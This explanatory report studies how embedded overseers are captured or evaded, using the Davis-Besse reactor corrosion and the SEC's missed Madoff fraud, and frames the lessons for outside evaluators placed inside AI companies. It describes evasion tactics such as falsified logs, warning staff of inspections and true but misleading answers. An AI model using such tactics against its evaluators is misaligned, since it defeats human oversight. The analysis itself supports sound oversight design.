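# Capture and evasion of embedded overseers: what regulated industries show and what it means for AI companies

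## What embedded oversight is and the ways it can fail

Embedded oversight means placing an outside checker inside the organisation they check, for months or years, while the checker still answers to someone else. Most embedded overseers work for governments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed inspectors at them since 1978, and the main regulator of a large American bank usually keeps a group of staff in the bank's offices. In 2026 outside evaluators took up similar positions inside two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The theory is that someone on the premises will find out what the firm would leave out of a report, and that a regulator who knows about a danger will act on it.

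Some overseers have missed serious hazards within their reach, and others have found one and not acted on it. The usual explanation is capture, which roughly means that the overseer has come to side with the firm. But a firm can also deceive an honest overseer, and some overseers are not capable of doing the job. The remedies differ, so it matters which explanation is correct.

### Why regulators post people on site

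A firm nearly always knows more about its own operations than its regulator does. The regulator can demand reports, but the firm writes them, and an incomplete or false report may look just like an honest one.

The NRC faced this problem in the 1970s. Its inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants, visiting a typical operating reactor about twice a month for two or three days at a time. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), Ernst Volgenau, who ran the agency's inspection office, told the commissioners that inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. According to the study his staff attached, they spent some 20 to 30 per cent of that quarter watching work or taking measurements, so only between 5 and 8 per cent of their working time went to checking anything first hand. For the rest, the agency relied on the plants' own records and statements.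 Volgenau did not accuse the plants of lying, but he thought it prudent to check whether their accounts were accurate.

He wanted more independent verification, which means checking a firm's statement against a source that the firm does not control. His staff had in mind both watching plant employees as they worked and repeating measurements afterwards to check the plant's figures.

Volgenau considered five arrangements, from the existing one up to an inspector in every control room around the clock. He recommended the middle option, at least one full-time inspector at every reactor site. His office projected that this would cost about 30 per cent more than the existing programme, raise hours on site from 175,000 to 375,000 a year, and increase direct observation and measurement eightfold. Continuous presence at operating reactors would have more than doubled the hours again. Volgenau doubted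 that continuous presence would add much confidence, since little of significance happens outside the main shift and a good inspector would have trouble filling the time.

Regulators had other motives besides knowledge. A two-year trial, in which two inspectors covered four sites, had suggested that plants paid more attention to the rules as their staff saw more of the inspectors. The staff study also acknowledged that an inspection programme that fails to convince the public will remain controversial whatever its technical merits. So resident inspectors serve partly to reassure the public, which they can do even if they find nothing.

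The agency also did not expect its inspectors to see everything. Its philosophy was that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant." The plant's owner is responsible for safety, and inspectors sample the owner's work to see whether its controls function.

### Residents and visitors

A resident inspector is an embedded overseer who works for a government regulator and is permanently posted to one site. In a December 2022 description of the job, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each nuclear plant. On a typical day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, ask employees about safety concerns and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded.

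A periodic examination is an on-site check that lasts days or months and then ends. Examiners who visit cost less than embedded overseers and can more easily stay independent of the firm, and an unannounced visit may catch the firm off guard. But the firm can also clean up for a visit and wait for it to end, and the examiner may never learn how the firm normally operates. The General Accounting Office (GAO), then the name of Congress's audit agency, found in 1983 that a resident inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully.

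Of the five American cases, two had resident or nearly resident overseers and three had visitors. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a corroding reactor, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which was close to residence. The visitors were the securities examiners who looked into Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment business, the mine inspectors at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, and the inspectors of the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

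The NRC has never fully settled how long a resident should stay at a site. In 1977 Volgenau's office acknowledged that inspectors were most likely to lose their objectivity under the option it preferred. Congress soon raised the same concern, and the agency responded with measures that included a three-year limit at each site. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997), by Joseph Callan, then the agency's executive director for operations, describes the later changes. The agency raised the limit to five years in 1981, when mortgage rates were making it hard to recruit people who would have to move house. It dropped the fixed limit in 1984, after GAO had warned that forced moves drove out experienced inspectors. It restored the five-year limit in 1988, and in 1997 it was planning a trial of seven years, which would also save $1.75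 million in moving costs. In 2022 the NRC gave the limit as seven years.

Much of this movement had to do with housing and budgets. Callan's paper also shows that the agency knew more about its residents' expertise than about their objectivity. Callan could report that in November 1997 the average resident had been at his or her current site for 1.36 years, and so was still within GAO's learning period. He had no measure of objectivity, only the judgement that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to it.

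That is the trade-off in embedded oversight. Time inside brings information, and it costs independence, and the cost is much harder to see.

### The forms of capture

In its broad sense, capture means that a regulator or its staff come to serve the interest of the firm they regulate. The Chicago economist George Stigler did much to make the idea famous. His article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit, though it never used the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Industries want the state to give them subsidies, keep out new rivals, curb substitute products and help fix prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.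 ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains that in his account a compact group of producers organises more easily than scattered consumers do, and can reward politicians with campaign money and later with jobs. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. The economist Sam Peltzman later took a milder view. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing rules, which may do good on balance but still favour large firms because small ones struggle to pay for compliance.

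Stigler's theory was meant to explain laws, quotas and licences. Applying it to an inspector in a plant requires a more detailed account of how influence reaches a person, and the literature offers three.

Material capture works through self-interest. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak lists bribes, agencies' dependence on fees from the firms they regulate, pressure from legislators whom the firms support, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. The revolving door, or movement of staff between regulators and firms, has its own research literature.

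Informational capture can happen without any reward to the overseer. The overseer depends on the firm's data, lacks the means to review them sceptically, and so comes to share the firm's conclusions. Kwak cites a variant that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described, in which interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions. An agency acting in good faith can be captured in either way.

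Cultural capture is Kwak's own subject. He means that regulators adopt the industry's way of seeing things through ordinary social influence, and he separates three routes:

- Identity: regulators trust people whom they count as members of their own group.
- Status: they defer to people whom they see as richer, cleverer or more prestigious.
- Relationships: they avoid hurting or disappointing people whom they know and will meet again.

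The evidence comes mostly from experiments on people who aren't inspectors. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Participants whom researchers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, though the labels were effectively random. A supermarket cashier's productivity rose and fell with that of the cashiers who sat behind her and could watch her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak concludes that a relationship puts more pressure on people when the other person can see more of what they do and when the two meet more often. Resident inspectors are highly visible to the staff they oversee and meet them often.

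Kwak offers one anecdote and a footnote about overseers who work inside a firm. In 2010 a team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but who worked for the bank's regular regulator. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The footnote explains that such regulators typically keep staff on site. The anecdote is suggestive, but how strongly these effects influence inspectors is unknown. Identity can also work against capture. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined because they wanted to protect the environment.

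He does not want to end close relationships between regulators and firms, since they also help the two sides share information. But he thinks cultural capture is harder to guard against than bribery. A better offer from the other side would win over a regulator who sells favours, but not one who has absorbed the industry's outlook and probably does not realise it.

### How to tell whether capture occurred

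People blame capture for almost every regulatory disaster, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think they do so far too easily. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the new railroad commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it.

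Their own definition is strict. Capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and when the industry's own intent and action bring this about. Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
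- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A bad outcome does not prove capture. Neither does a benefit to industry, which might come from coincidence, mistakes, bureaucratic drift or a rule that also serves the public. Motive is a reason to investigate, but it is not proof either. Carpenter and Moss call several scandals plausible but unproven cases of capture, including two that resemble the Madoff and offshore cases. In one, regulators missed investment fraud while staff moved between Washington and Wall Street. In the other, officials ignored the risk of a spill while they socialised with oil managers. The Civil Aeronautics Board is the closest they know to a proven case, and even there they find proof of industry intent elusive.

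A test this strict will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this and judge over-diagnosis the more common error. Kwak often falls short of their standard, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he fully concedes "the identification problem", since regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. In his earlier chapter, he answers that ignoring an influence because nobody can isolate it leaves agencies protected only against bribery.

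Both positions seem right for different purposes. A regulator designing a rotation rule can act on a plausible risk, but someone explaining a particular failure needs evidence. The first of the three requirements is easier to meet for inspection than for the banking policy that Kwak studied. Economists can argue for years about whether a rule on late fees served the public, while it is usually simpler to judge whether a plant should have repaired a leak. The third requirement is still hard to meet, because an inspector may come to share the plant's view without anyone at the plant having planned it. That counts as capture in the broad sense, but it does not support an accusation against the firm.

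Carpenter and Moss distinguish two kinds of capture. In the kind Stigler worried about, industries acquire regulation to keep rivals out. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or get regulators to enforce them feebly. When a firm captures an inspectorate, the result will look like corrosive capture, with the rule still on the books but nobody applying it.

### Evasion, incompetence and the five stages

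Evasion is whatever a firm does to keep an overseer from seeing or understanding something, whether or not the overseer is captured. Examples include locking doors, falsifying logs, warning staff that an inspector has arrived, and giving answers that are true but misleading. Oversight can also fail through ordinary incompetence, when an honest overseer whom nobody has deceived lacks the training, time or curiosity to understand what they see.

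Congress raised two worries when it asked the NRC for a report on the resident inspector programme, which the agency delivered in 1980. One inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant (incompetence), and daily contact might erode his objectivity (capture). Congress did not raise evasion, although a main reason for posting inspectors at the plants had been the NRC's reliance on the plants' own records.

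The three explanations call for conflicting remedies. Rotating inspectors every few years may limit capture, but their replacements know less, which makes them more prone to incompetence and easier to fool. More hours on site make it harder to hide things but also give friendships more time to form.

Knowing where oversight broke down helps show which explanation fits a case. Oversight has five stages: access, observation, interpretation, escalation and action. Suppose a resident inspector works at a chemical plant where a valve on a pressurised line has begun to leak.

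Access means that the overseer can get into the room. If the manager tells her that the area is closed for cleaning and she accepts this, oversight stops there. Observation means that she or her instruments detect the leak. Even with a key to every door, she may miss it because the night crew mopped the floor before she arrived. Interpretation means working out what she has seen. She may notice water under the valve but take it for condensation, perhaps because the shift supervisor told her so and she has no gauge of her own. Escalation means reporting the finding to someone with the authority to act on it. It fails if she mentions the leak to the supervisor but leaves it out of her report, or if her own superior strikes the paragraph. The last step, action, fails if an official who could order a repair reads that the valve is leaking but lets the plant run until its next planned shutdown.

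The NRC's resident inspectors follow much the same route in practice. They raise significant problems with the plant's operators and inform their own management, and the agency then considers whether to take enforcement action.

Knowing the stage at which oversight failed narrows the possible causes but does not identify the cause. Evasion mostly affects access, observation and interpretation, because a firm can control where inspectors go, what they see and what they are told. Capture can affect any stage. Escalation and action depend mostly on people inside the regulator, so a failure there is harder to blame on concealment, though it might still come from overwork or from a superior who honestly thought the leak trivial. Interpretation is the most ambiguous of the five stages. The inspector who wrote "condensation" may have believed a lie, may never have learned what a failing valve looks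 like, or may have preferred not to make trouble for people she eats lunch with. A maintenance log in which the supervisor had already recorded the leak would be evidence of a lie, and the inspector's training record might reveal a gap in her knowledge. To test the third explanation, one would have to read her other reports and see whether she nearly always resolved doubtful cases in the plant's favor.

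## Davis-Besse: resident inspectors at a corroding reactor, 2000–2002

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In early March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube in the lid of its reactor found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout.

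The residents had access and knew about nearly every symptom of the leak, but they failed mainly because they did not understand what the symptoms meant. In the autumn of 2001, officials at the agency's headquarters came to believe that the reactor was probably leaking. They drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but then let it run for seven weeks past that date. There is also some evidence, though weaker, that the plant's owner evaded oversight.

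### How the hole formed

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The operator dissolves boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel head, an 80-ton carbon steel cap 18 feet across, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Boric acid can corrode carbon steel, so the inside of the head has a stainless steel lining, but the outside does not. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head, most of them for the control rods.

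The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under stress in hot reactor water. A crack around a nozzle may snap it off and leave a hole through which coolant pours out. A crack along the nozzle's length is less likely to do that, but it lets water seep onto the bare outer surface of the head. The NRC and the industry expected this water to flash into steam and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do little damage. Sometimes, though, part of the water stays liquid. As it evaporates, the remaining acid becomes more concentrated, and in tests such solutions have eaten away more than four inches of carbon steel in a year.

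According to the engineers who advised GAO on *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), this is evidently what happened at Davis-Besse. Nozzle 3 had a long lengthwise crack. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that it had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The NRC allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources.

Workers found the cavity partly by luck. Contractors had machined away part of Nozzle 3 to repair it, and when they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped sideways, which the six and a half inches of steel around it should have prevented. The liner beneath the cavity was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup safety systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary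 analysis in May 2004, the NRC estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way. The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### What the residents saw

The corroded steel itself was hard to see. Insulation covered the head, and even with the reactor shut down, staff could inspect it only by pushing a camera through 18 small openings, called mouse-holes, around the base of the structure above it. The company considered cutting larger openings in 1990, cancelled the plan in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

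There were plain signs of a leak elsewhere in the building. Until 1998, unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. That year it rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of trouble with a relief valve, and the increase masked the much smaller leak on the reactor head. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate then settled between 0.15 and 0.25, several times its old level. In its inspection report for the period, the NRC judged the company's efforts to reduce the leakage effective. The rate was well below the limit of one gallon a minute, and nobody at the agency pressed the company about why it was still higher than before 1998.

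Boric acid was also collecting on the air coolers around the reactor. Staff had seldom needed to clean them before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The engineer in charge told investigators for the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) that he started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as the coolers were clean.

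The filters on the monitors that sample the building's air for radiation normally lasted a month. From late 1998, staff had to change them every week, and at times every day. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, which meant steel was rusting somewhere near the reactor, and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak. The NRC task force considered this the critical piece of information that should have changed the agency's view of the whole problem.

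The resident inspectors discussed the leakage or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports, covering February to September 1999. In reports from that summer and autumn, they called the clogged filters a "distraction to plant personnel." The last of the five recorded that the source of the rust was still unknown and that FirstEnergy planned a thorough search during its next refuelling outage, in the spring of 2000. As far as the task force could tell, the company carried out only its routine checks in that outage, and no NRC inspector followed up on the promised search.

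The outage gave the residents their best chance to find the problem. When the reactor shut down in April 2000, staff found red and brown deposits that had flowed out of the mouse-holes and pooled on the rim of the head. An internal problem report estimated their volume at 15 gallons and included photographs. On a video of the inspection, employees sound astonished and talk of "mountains" and "piles" of boron. In places the boron filled the gap between the steel and the insulation and blocked the camera.

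A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rust-coloured acid. The inspector did not remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He said the photographs would not have worried him anyway, because he did not then know what rust and boric acid on the head might indicate, and he assumed the company would deal with it before restarting. The other resident routinely read all such reports and thought it quite possible that he had read this one, though he did not recall it either. Because the plant planned to clean the head, he would have considered the matter settled.

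Two years earlier, the former senior resident inspector had given the task force a slightly different account. He said he had known about boric acid on the head at the start of the outage, had decided not to look into it and had not told his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, but not many. The colour matters because dry boric acid leaves white deposits, while red or brown deposits contain corroded steel.

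The senior resident also had a particular reason to trust the plant. In 1998 boric acid attacked three nuts on another valve at Davis-Besse and dissolved one completely. He carried out the NRC's special inspection of that incident, the agency cited FirstEnergy for a violation in August 1999, and the company promised better procedures and training. He thought well of these plans and relied on them in 2000. But the NRC never checked whether the company had kept its promises, and the special inspection did not use the agency's written procedure for inspecting a plant's defences against boric acid.

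The senior resident was familiar with boric acid corrosion but still misread the evidence. The NRC had known about the problem since at least 1979, and in 1988 it had asked every plant of this type to set up a programme against it. In 1993 the industry analysed whether a leaking nozzle might corrode the head and concluded that staff would notice such a leak in time, and the NRC agreed. Little of this reached the people who needed it. The regional inspector who oversaw the checks on the head in 2000 told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, though the agency sent out only about six such documents a year on all subjects. In 1999 the NRC had also closed the office that collected lessons from operating reactors, to gain efficiency.

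### What reached the regional office

The residents reported a good deal to their superiors. Their supervisor, a branch chief in the NRC's regional office in Illinois, made numerous entries about the cooler cleanings and the filters in his daily logbook over about three years. He told the NRC task force that he normally raised such matters at the region's daily staff meeting, which senior managers attended and headquarters staff joined by telephone. One manager remembered the filter problem and another remembered a briefing about the coolers, but the rest recalled neither. None of them asked for a closer inspection.

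The senior resident never told his supervisor about the boric acid on the head. The NRC might not have acted even if he had. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs significant, and the region did not consider the leak significant. The leak rate was within the limit, and FirstEnergy always had an explanation, either steam from the relief valve or leaks from the bolted joints above the head.

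The NRC could have tested both explanations. Steam from that valve carries much less boric acid than the reactor's water does, so it was a poor explanation for the state of the coolers. The task force found no sign that anyone at the agency had raised this point. The company inspected the joints during a shutdown in 1999 and found no leaks, yet many of its staff went on blaming them.

Other circumstances made scrutiny less likely. The NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer, and its regional managers gave such plants much less attention in their assessment meetings because they had troubled plants elsewhere to deal with. The senior project engineer post for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year beginning in June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. During the 2000 outage, the agency introduced an oversight system that limited inspection reports to matters of more than minor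 significance. The leak symptoms then no longer appeared in the reports.

In February 2001 a team of inspectors examined how well the plant dealt with its own problems. They chose their samples from a list of abbreviated descriptions. One described boric acid found leaking from the mouse-holes during an inspection of the reactor, but only the full entry gave the colour, the thickness and the figure of 15 gallons. The team did not select that entry, and the supervisor, who still did not consider the leakage significant, had not suggested it.

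### The decision to wait

In the spring of 2001 operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which can cause a nozzle to break off. In August the NRC issued a bulletin to the operators of similar reactors. It asked those with the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Nearly all agreed to inspect by then. FirstEnergy proposed to inspect in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown it had already scheduled for the end of March.

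NRC staff had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked and leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The plant's licence forbade any leakage through the reactor vessel, so a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown. But the agency decided that it could not order one on that ground without direct proof, which nobody could get without shutting the reactor down. GAO called this a Catch-22. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit group, argued that an agency that insisted on irrefutable proof would probably never issue a shutdown order. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

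The staff looked for another legal route and drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such a case, so they used the five safety principles in the rules for amending a licence. In mid-September they judged that Davis-Besse satisfied only one of the five, and later that autumn they concluded that it probably did not satisfy that one either.

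At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the shutdown order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and bring the shutdown forward to February 16, 2002. Some of the NRC's staff were uneasy, but none told management that the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle from the reactor head. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

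The concessions were worth little. One NRC official called them "window dressing," since running the reactor seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The staff did value the promise of a dedicated operator, but they learned after the decision that FirstEnergy had never planned to assign one and would add the task to an operator's other duties.

GAO could not establish why the NRC agreed. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision, though its own guidance required one, and it did not send FirstEnergy a written assessment until a year later. The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the NRC's position.

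### The core-damage estimate

Some officials said that they had relied on a calculation of the risk. It multiplied two numbers. The NRC estimated the chance that a cracked nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would go on to damage the core, about 1 in 370. Together they give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

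The agency treated the seven extra weeks as a tenth of a year and calculated a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Seven weeks is closer to 0.13 of a year, which would raise the result by about a third, but that error is minor compared with the others.

GAO compared the estimate with the NRC's own guidelines:

| Added risk of core damage | NRC estimate for Davis-Besse | NRC guideline |
|---|---|---|
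| Per year | 5.4 in 100,000 | At 1 in 100,000 or more, the agency would generally refuse a licence change |
| Over the seven weeks | 5 in 1,000,000 | Above 0.5 in 1,000,000, the agency considers the risk too high for relaxing a plant's technical limits |

The plant's normal risk of core damage from all causes was between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000 a year. The nozzles alone roughly doubled that risk while the reactor kept running.

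NRC officials replied that the risk was temporary and that they had allowed much higher levels at other plants. The reply has some merit, because the yearly guideline applies to changes that may last for the rest of a plant's life. But the estimate was also ten times the guideline for short periods. In February 2004, after GAO had challenged the figures, the agency said that its yearly estimate had actually been ten times lower. GAO did not find the lower number in any earlier document, and several of the staff involved remembered the original estimate as relatively high.

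GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, pointed out that the calculation also ignored corrosion of the head, the hazard actually present, and covered only cracks running around a nozzle. They thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, since French plants had reported it over the previous decade and laboratory tests were widely available. The staff had not calculated a margin of error either, and the consultants believed it would have been so wide as to make the estimate of questionable value.

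It is unclear how much the estimate mattered. One official favoured the shutdown order because he thought the data were too thin for any such estimate. Another recommended accepting FirstEnergy's offer and said he had ignored the estimate.

### Evasion, misreading and the choice not to act

Incompetence explains most of what the residents did. The regional office and many of the plant's own engineers also believed that dry boric acid on a hot head was harmless. The residents' dependence on FirstEnergy made this worse. They accepted, without independent verification, the company's explanations of the leak and its assurance that it would clean the head, which resembles informational capture. Nothing in the two investigations suggests that gifts, job prospects or friendship influenced them. The 1999 violation, which followed the senior resident's own inspection, is evidence against the idea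 that he habitually favoured the plant.

It is harder to say whether FirstEnergy evaded oversight. Some of its records were wrong. A work order from the 2000 outage recorded that staff had cleaned the head "without deviations," but a video made afterwards shows deposits still in place. The company's quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading the paperwork, without watching the work or the videos. Some people at the plant also knew what red deposits meant. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer ended a talk on the corroded valve at an industry workshop with the line "May your boric acid always be white!" That autumn FirstEnergy sent the NRC replies to the bulletin that may not have matched its own files on the acid it had found in 1998 and 2000, the photographs, and how little of the head its staff could see.

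None of this proves an intent to deceive, since a company that misunderstood its own reactor could have produced the same paperwork. GAO deliberately did not address the question in its May 2004 report. At the time, the NRC's Office of Investigations and the Justice Department were still examining what FirstEnergy had known and whether its statements had been complete and accurate.

The NRC gave more weight to those statements than GAO did. It argued that it must rely heavily on plants to tell it the truth, as the law requires, and that accurate replies in 2001 might have exposed the damage months sooner. GAO answered that NRC officials already knew some of the missing facts and could have asked for the rest. GAO's answer seems right. NRC staff had found FirstEnergy's records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections so poor that they gave the company no credit for those inspections in the risk estimate,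 yet they did not review the findings themselves. They did give credit for a 1996 inspection in which, by a company engineer's own account, the camera had reached only 50 to 60 per cent of the head. The corrosion had also taken years, and better answers in the last few months would not have excused the earlier failures.

The officials responsible chose to allow the seven-week delay. By November 2001 they already thought a leak was likely, and they had the authority to order a shutdown and a drafted order to which nobody had raised a legal objection. They did not know about the cavity in the reactor head, but they accepted a risk above their own guidelines in return for concessions that at least one of them thought worthless.

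The evidence that this was capture falls short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set. The best evidence is the Inspector General's finding, since an agency that puts a company's costs ahead of its own safety rules is serving the company's interest. The NRC also drew $546 million of its $626 million budget for 2004 from fees on the businesses it regulates, a possible route to material capture. But this was a single decision rather than a pattern, and it is not unusual for a company to ask for more time. Excessive confidence in a calculation would explain the decision about as well as capture would.

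### Inspection after Davis-Besse

The NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew, and the plant, the NRC and the rest of the industry for not learning from earlier leaks. The NRC accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. These included better training on boric acid, inspections of plants' corrosion programmes, and closer attention to small rises in leakage. One of the two it rejected was that the NRC review how companies weigh costs when they decide on repairs.

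GAO found that by March 2004 the NRC had completed fewer than half of the changes. GAO was more concerned that the task force had not analysed the decision to let the reactor run, or proposed any way to judge a company's safety culture, meaning whether its managers and staff put safety before production. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions and a method for spotting a plant's decline early. The NRC refused both, saying that its existing guidance was sufficient and that judging a company's culture would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that inspectors could assess programmes and behaviour without telling managers how to run the plant, as regulators in Finland, Canada and Britain already did. The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety also wanted it to develop such a method.

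Staffing was the other weak point. Inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, while the vessel head was corroding. In May 2003 about 12 per cent of sites had only one resident inspector, and that year the NRC had to borrow staff from other work and hire contractors to finish its basic inspections. New checks on vessel heads and on how plants handled their own problems would take at least another 200 hours per reactor each year. GAO warned that the NRC would have to add inspectors or cut back elsewhere. By December 2022 the NRC reported at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

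More resident inspectors would not by themselves have solved the problem of choosing which problems to review. A plant may record thousands of problems in a year, and under the revised procedure inspectors still chose only three to six for close annual review. Inspectors told GAO that they tried to pick those most important to safety, but before March 2002 the inspectors at Davis-Besse would probably not have picked the boric acid.

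## Bernard Madoff: examinations that never checked the trades, 1992–2008

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, never stationed anyone at Bernard Madoff's firm. Its examiners came in response to complaints and left after weeks or months. But they made much the same mistake as the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who had accepted the plant's own explanations of its leak. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's investment business, and nobody involved confirmed with an outside source that the trades on his clients' statements had taken place.

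The SEC had ample access, since it could demand records from Madoff and from almost everyone he claimed to trade with. Oversight failed at observation, because the staff looked mainly at papers Madoff supplied. It also failed at interpretation, because when the staff caught him in contradictions, they accepted his answers.

### The fraud

Madoff ran two businesses under one name. One was a genuine and well-known market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at the prices it quotes. The other managed private clients' money, much of it from feeder funds, which collect money from investors and hand it to another manager. This second business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff reported steady gains and invented the trades behind them. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all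 of it fictitious. He pleaded guilty the following March and received a 150-year prison sentence.

Within days of Madoff's confession, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's Inspector General, David Kotz, to find out why it had missed the fraud. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million e-mails and interviewed 122 people. His office reported its findings in August 2009 in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (OIG-509). Kotz told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and could have uncovered the scheme at any point in those years.

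### The associates whom the SEC did pursue

The first complaint concerned Avellino & Bienes, an unregistered firm that offered "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high and steady returns. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme. They learned in 1992 that the firm placed all its customers' money with Madoff and claimed to have gone years without a loss. They made sure the customers got their money back, then stopped investigating. According to Kotz, they seem not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid those customers out of other clients' accounts.

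The SEC examined Madoff's firm that year. The staff planned to compare the shares he claimed to hold for Avellino & Bienes with the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which show how many shares of each stock a bank or broker holds. This was the right test, but the staff got the DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC.

### Markopolos and the missing options

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that sold a product similar to Madoff's. His marketing colleagues kept asking him to match Madoff's returns, and he concluded that nobody could. According to Kotz, he took his case to the SEC's Boston office in 2000. Markopolos gave the year as 1999 in a later submission, which *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)* (Knab, 2008) reprinted in part. He returned with longer versions in March 2001 and October 2005.

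Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He said he then sold call options on the index, which brought in cash but gave up any gain above a set level, and bought put options, which paid out if the index fell below a lower level. An investor who does this still gains and loses with the market between the two levels.

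Madoff's results did not fit that pattern. In his 2001 notes, now among the SEC's Madoff exhibits (2001), Markopolos pointed out that the fund had lost money in only 3 of 87 months, while the market had fallen in 26. The correlation between the fund's returns and the market's was 0.06, close to zero. In August 1998 the S&P 500 lost 14.58 per cent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 per cent. The one publicly traded fund that Markopolos knew to use a similar method had earned 10.27 per cent a year since 1993, compared with Madoff's 15.62 per cent.

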